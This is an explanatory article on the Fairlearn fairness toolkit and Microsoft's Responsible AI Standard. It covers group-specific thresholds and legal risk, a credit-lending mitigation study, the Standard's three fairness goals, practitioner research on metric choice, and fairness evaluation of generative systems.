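ThresholdOptimizer and CorrelationRemover both need each new applicant's group as input. ThresholdOptimizer applies a different rule to each group, and CorrelationRemover adjusts the applicant's data by an amount that depends on the group. Two people who differ only in sex could therefore get different decisions. Fairlearn's maintainers point out that in areas covered by discrimination law, a court might regard separate thresholds as disparate treatment in the United States or direct discrimination in the European Union.

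Dudík, Chen and colleagues were more definite about US lending in *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit* (2020). They wrote that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act made it illegal to use sex in this way when deciding on loans, and that only age had a narrow exception.

The reduction algorithms need the sensitive feature only during training, provided that the team leaves it out of the model's inputs. Even then, some legal risk may remain. Dudík and colleagues noted that lawyers were still debating whether a lender could let sex inform the training.

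Deleting the sensitive feature doesn't solve the problem either. Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* gives the example of US postcodes, from which a model can pick up much of the information about race.

### The Microsoft and EY credit study

Dudík and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft and the accounting and consulting firm EY, tried Fairlearn on more than 300,000 past loan applications, each with 121 inputs. About 8% of the applicants had defaulted. They trained a model on 70% of the data, using a common method based on decision trees, and tested it on the rest. They did not give the model the applicants' sex.

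The model still treated men and women differently. It wrongly rejected more men, and it approved a larger share of the women who went on to default. The researchers then tried ThresholdOptimizer and GridSearch.

| | Original model | ThresholdOptimizer | GridSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women rejected, among those who would have repaid | 27% | 31% | 32% |
| Men rejected, among those who would have repaid | 35% | 31% | 33% |
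| Women approved, among those who defaulted | 37% | 34% | 32% |
| Men approved, among those who defaulted | 31% | 35% | 33% |
| Equalized odds difference | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Weighted error rate | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Both algorithms cut the gap from 0.08 to 0.01 without a statistically significant rise in the weighted error rate, the study's measure of cost to the lender. Moving the original model's single cut-off until the gap fell to 0.04 would have raised the weighted error rate to 0.40.

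Some applicants were worse off even though the error rate didn't change. With GridSearch, the share of creditworthy women whom the model rejected rose by five percentage points, while the share for men fell by two. In return, the model approved fewer women who would default. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on how much each mistake hurts the applicant, and the researchers acknowledge that they treated the costs as the same for both sexes. The finding about the lender's costs also depends on their assumption that a default costs the lender 11.5 times as much as turning away a good customer.

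The study shows that a large gap can sometimes be reduced with little loss in model performance, but it covers one dataset, and some of its authors had developed Fairlearn. The data are not public. Contributors recreated the exercise for Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions* using 30,000 credit card records from Taiwan, adding an artificial input to produce a similar disparity.

ThresholdOptimizer left gaps of less than 0.01 in one error rate and about 0.04 in the other, but balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on defaulters and non-defaulters, fell from 0.80 to 0.76. The contributors also ran ExponentiatedGradient with a limit of 0.01 and, to avoid random decisions, kept only one of the models it trained, which had gaps of 0.08 and 0.09. The limit applies to the mixture of models, so a team that uses a single model has to test it separately.

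### Does Fairlearn reduce fairness to a number?

Critics object that fairness toolkits turn a social and political question into a number to optimise. Fairlearn's maintainers accept much of this criticism. Their *Fairness in Machine Learning* describes a "formalism trap", in which people mistake a mathematical criterion for everything that fairness means. It adds that mathematics cannot determine whether demographic parity or equalized odds matters more when the two conflict.

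Fairlearn focuses on allocation and quality-of-service harms partly because these are the easiest to measure. It deals only with group fairness, so its metrics can't show whether the lender treated two similar individuals alike, or gave a rejected applicant a reason and a chance to appeal. It also doesn't detect bias in datasets or recommend a mitigation algorithm. The maintainers have not studied its use on images or text, although its metrics work with any classifier's results.

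Most importantly, an algorithm may provably bring a metric close to zero, but according to Fairlearn's *Mitigations*, "this does not mean that the results are fair".

Given these warnings, Fairlearn's makers can't justly be accused of confusing fairness with a metric, but a hurried team could still make that mistake. It could report an equalized odds difference of zero for the levelled-down loan model without mentioning that group B had gained nothing. A reviewer should therefore ask for MetricFrame's results for every group, before and after mitigation, with the number of people in each.

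## How the two tools have been used at Microsoft and elsewhere

Both tools are advisory, but Microsoft's binding Responsible AI Standard drew some of its requirements from the checklist and recommends Fairlearn by name. The standard's first version took effect inside Microsoft in autumn 2019. More than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers and engineers wrote the second, which Microsoft published as the *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022).

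In its reference guide to the Standard, which lists the academic work behind the second version, Microsoft states that many elements of the checklist "became requirements". It doesn't identify them, so any matching of individual checklist items to requirements is a guess.

### The Standard's fairness goals

The Standard has three fairness goals, and a system may fall under more than one.

| Goal | Systems it covers | What the team must define | Recommends Fairlearn? |
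|---|---|---|---|
| F1: quality of service | Those that may work less well for some groups, if Microsoft could remedy this by building them differently | Metrics, any minimum performance level for all groups, and the largest acceptable gap | Yes |
| F2: allocation | Those that directly affect who gets resources or opportunities in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare | Metrics, and the largest acceptable gap in allocation rates | Yes |
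| F3: stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs | Those whose outputs describe or depict people, cultures or society | A plan for evaluating these risks | No |

Under every goal, the team first identifies the groups at risk, including groups defined by a combination of factors. It records them in an Impact Assessment, a form that Microsoft requires for all its AI systems. The team then tests the system, reconsiders the design, documents the results, decides how often to repeat the tests, and tells customers about the remaining problems. F1 and F2 also require the team to check how well its datasets cover each group, to collect data to fill the gaps, and to consult a lawyer about tradeoffs.

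The goals cover nearly the same harms as the checklist, though F3 combines the representational harms. Much of the sequence is also familiar, especially the step of setting a limit on the gap between groups.

However, the Standard is weaker than the checklist in two places. The checklist has items on asking affected people for their views, whereas the Standard only recommends working with them. The checklist also repeatedly prompts a team to consider stopping, which none of the Standard's fairness goals do. A team that misses its own F1 target must try to shrink the gap, document any factors that justify what remains, and inform customers. Other parts of the Standard can still stop a project. For example, reviewers have to approve the Impact Assessment before development starts, and the Office of Responsible AI examines sensitive uses.

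On a plain reading, F2 is also closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. It calls for a limit on the gap between the rates at which groups receive resources or opportunities, which are their selection rates. The perfect loan predictor from the earlier example would have a gap of 0.20, and a Microsoft team would need to justify it, perhaps by citing the groups' different repayment rates.

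The Standard recommends Fairlearn for measuring and reducing gaps, but only "if appropriate for the system", so a Microsoft team can comply without using it.

### The speech-to-text case

When Microsoft released the Standard, it cited speech-to-text errors as an example of the kind of failure it hoped to prevent. A March 2020 academic study of speech-to-text products from across the technology industry found that error rates for members of some Black and African American communities were nearly double those for white users. In *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (2022), the company acknowledged that its testing before release had not properly accounted for how people from different backgrounds and regions speak.

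Microsoft hired a sociolinguist to help it understand this variation and tried to collect speech from a wider range of people. It had to work out how to approach communities respectfully, and concluded that teams should bring in such experts early. Microsoft says the Standard records this approach. F1 does recommend consulting subject experts on what affects performance for each group, and it requires teams to collect data where coverage is poor.

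This is good evidence of how an outside audit changed Microsoft's practice, but weaker evidence that the change helped users, because Microsoft gave no error rates measured after the work. Microsoft also did not mention using either the checklist or Fairlearn.

In the same announcement, Microsoft said it was retiring features of its Azure Face service that inferred people's emotions, gender and age. Its reasons for retiring emotion inference included the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are and doubts about whether the inferences held across regions and demographic groups. A team that started by comparing error rates might have missed the more basic question of whether the system could measure emotion at all.

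### Fairlearn's dashboard and Azure

Fairlearn once included an interactive dashboard that ran in Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. Users could see how a model's predictions affected each group and compare several models. Fairlearn removed the dashboard in version 0.7.0, released in July 2021. Microsoft now maintains it as the FairnessDashboard in its Responsible AI Toolbox, which Fairlearn's maintainers describe as building on their library. Fairlearn now offers static charts that users produce with code.

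The Standard pairs Fairlearn with Error Analysis, which helps a team find the conditions in which a model fails, and InterpretML, which helps explain which inputs affect a model's predictions. The Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's cloud service for building models, offers similar explanations. According to Microsoft's documentation, these can cover a whole model, one decision (such as a rejected loan) or a chosen set of cases.

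Suppose the lender finds that its model rejects too many creditworthy people in group B. Fairlearn can measure the gap, and an explanation tool might then show that the model relies heavily on how long applicants have lived at their current address. The team would still have to decide whether that is a fair reason to refuse someone a loan.

### How teams choose metrics, groups and data

Requiring teams to choose metrics, groups and data does not ensure that they choose well. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, by Madaio and colleagues, is the most detailed account of how teams make these choices. The researchers worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three unnamed technology companies. They interviewed a product manager from each team for 30 to 60 minutes. Seven teams then attended two 90-minute workshops to design a disaggregated evaluation of their own product.

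The workshops were two to six weeks apart. The researchers encouraged the teams to continue the design work between workshops, but none of the teams discussed it.

Most teams had no obvious metric. A team working on text prediction usually counted how often people accepted its suggestions. One member objected that "usage is not a success metric", since people may accept a suggestion that serves them badly.

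The fraud specialists on a team building a fraud detector wanted a strict model, but the business side didn't want to flag almost every client. The dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight", and the team eventually gave in to the business side. Its technical manager explained that "the customer defines what is the best metric". The customers were money-transfer companies, and the people whose payments the system might wrongly block had no part in the discussion.

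Teams also had too little contact with affected people to know which groups to examine. They relied on their own experience instead, and set priorities in several ways that could leave out the people most at risk:

- Some wanted to start with problems that were easy to fix. One team mentioned speakers of British English, although the researchers doubted that this group received especially bad service.
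- Some considered which failures might go viral or damage the brand, which favours groups that can attract publicity.
- Almost every team described a company practice of ranking markets by business opportunity. People in low-ranked markets could wait longest for both the product and a fairness assessment.
- Even teams that tried to judge the severity of harm often had to guess, and multiplying it by the number of users could push small groups down the list.

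Privacy rules also made it hard to collect people's demographic details, so several teams considered asking their own colleagues for data. One participant pointed out that such data would only cover "people who type like us, talk like us". A speech or writing tool could then pass its fairness test because the data left out the people the tool served worst.

Managers often wanted evidence of harm before they would pay for an assessment, but the teams needed the assessment to produce that evidence. Participants asked for company-wide help, including a list of groups that every team had to consider and a shared store of test data. Microsoft's Standard meets part of the first request by requiring teams to identify groups and referring them to guidance on age, gender identity and ancestry in North America. It leaves much more to the team outside North America.

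The study describes what can go wrong but doesn't measure how often it happens. Six of the seven workshop teams worked on language technology, and participation was voluntary. The researchers called for studies of companies that require these evaluations. Such studies would better test rules like Microsoft's.

### Fairlearn outside Microsoft

Fairlearn has had independent governance since 2021, but its outlook still owes a lot to Microsoft's researchers. When Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology and colleagues described the project in 2023, three of its six maintainers worked at Microsoft, and a fourth, Madaio, had contributed while working there before moving to Google. All six are still among the nine maintainers Fairlearn lists.

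According to notes from Fairlearn's community calls (2022), volunteers, students and maintainers met weekly to discuss code, examples and documentation. Proposed changes piled up because too few people had the statistical knowledge to review them. In one call, participants considered seeking money from Google for a technical writer, but some were uneasy about the sponsorship.

Fairlearn remains active. The piwheels package index lists seven full releases from October 2022 to June 2026, ending with version 0.14.0. The changes in the *v0.14.0* release notes are mostly maintenance, such as support for newer versions of Python and the scientific computing library SciPy. This work helps teams that already use Fairlearn but doesn't extend the library to new kinds of harm.

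In 2021, Fairlearn's maintainers named text, computer vision and speech among the areas they wanted to cover, and invited contributors to build examples. Five years later, they still have not studied text or images, so a team that applies the metrics to either will find little advice.

Fairlearn's FAQ compares it with other open-source toolkits. The best-known alternatives are AIF360, which began at IBM, and Aequitas, which began at the University of Chicago.

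| Toolkit | Latest release as of June 2026 | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | 0.14.0, June 2026 | Assessment and mitigation, with guidance on the social context |
| AIF360 | 0.6.1, April 2024 | Assessment and mitigation, with a broad catalogue of methods |
| Aequitas | 1.1.0, February 2026 | Auditing and reporting |

The comparison comes from Fairlearn's own maintainers, though the release dates are easy to check. A team that wants a particular published algorithm may be more likely to find it in AIF360, but would need to check that it works with the team's current software. Dudík looked through AIF360's features for ideas in 2022. The notes from that week suggest that many of its methods for adjusting data were simply implementations of research papers, and that it was unclear which would be most useful to data scientists. AIF360's longer list of methods is therefore not necessarily an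 advantage.

### What toolkit users wanted

In 2021, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh of the University of Cambridge used a focus group, interviews and a survey to compare six open-source fairness toolkits with what practitioners needed. According to Thirunahari's slides, *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, users complained that the toolkits were hard to learn and gave little guidance on choosing a metric. The toolkits either overwhelmed users with information or oversimplified the results, and the results needed "translation" for non-technical colleagues. Users struggled to adapt the toolkits to their own cases and fit them into existing software.

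Fairlearn has since improved on several of these points. Its user guide now combines code with explanations of social context, and its maintainers try to base examples on realistic uses and actual harms. The library follows the conventions of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning package, so many data scientists can use it in their existing work. Weerts and colleagues cite Lee and Singh's study but don't present these changes as a response to it.

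Other complaints about Fairlearn still apply. Users have to choose a mitigation algorithm themselves, which may be sensible. They also have less to show colleagues who don't read code, because the dashboard moved to Microsoft's Toolbox.

The Fairlearn project considers it unwise to add support for the four-fifths rule. In February 2022, participants in a community call discussed a report by Parity AI that had praised Fairlearn for not fixating on the rule. They recognised that people expected such a threshold from a fairness toolkit, and agreed that the documentation should explain why Fairlearn didn't support it.

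### Telling real use from demonstrations

Anyone can use Fairlearn under its open-source licence without telling the maintainers, so its use is hard to measure. Download counts are a poor guide because automated systems may install the same package many times, and a citation may only mean that a researcher compared a new algorithm with one of Fairlearn's.

The Microsoft and EY credit study and its public version are worked examples that show what Fairlearn can do, but neither shows that a lender changed how it made decisions. Microsoft recommends Fairlearn in the Standard, so the company considers it suitable for its teams, but the recommendation doesn't show how many of them use it.

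The evidence for the checklist is more direct but very limited. The 2024 customisation study included only a few previous users, who described their experience but provided no before-and-after measurements.

A convincing account of how either tool was used would name the system and the groups, give the results for each group, and explain what the team changed or why it went ahead anyway. Microsoft has to publish some of this for its own platform services in Transparency Notes, which describe a service's abilities and limits to customers. Under F1, the notes must identify groups for which performance may fall below the team's minimum and gaps between groups that may exceed its limit. Customers can therefore ask for this information even if Microsoft doesn't disclose which software produced it.

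### Generative systems

A chatbot or image generator can easily fall under F3, because its outputs often describe or depict people. But F3 is the least specific of the three fairness goals, because it requires a plan and an evaluation but, unlike F1 and F2, doesn't require the team to set a limit in advance. Microsoft acknowledged in 2022 that methods for reducing the harms F3 covers were less advanced than those for the other two goals.

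For evaluation, the Standard recommends red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful outputs. Red teaming can reveal a serious problem quickly, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter it. The Standard also recommends CheckList, which is a method for testing language software and is unrelated to the AI Fairness Checklist.

Fairlearn can help with part of this work once someone has turned the outputs into data. Suppose a team asks a model to write job references for 500 women and 500 men with the same qualifications, and trained raters mark each reference that relies on a stereotype. If they mark 60 of the women's references and 20 of the men's, Fairlearn's MetricFrame can report rates of 12% and 4%. Even equal rates would not be reassuring if both were high. The harder part is deciding beforehand what counts as a stereotype, who should judge it and whether the prompts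 resemble real use.

Microsoft's first Responsible AI Transparency Report, published in 2024, includes case studies of how the company applies its policies to generative AI releases. The Standard remains central to those policies, and Microsoft calls it "the cornerstone of our governance framework" in its *Responsible AI* article about its internal projects. Teams must therefore assess fairness whether or not Aether's fairness group still meets.
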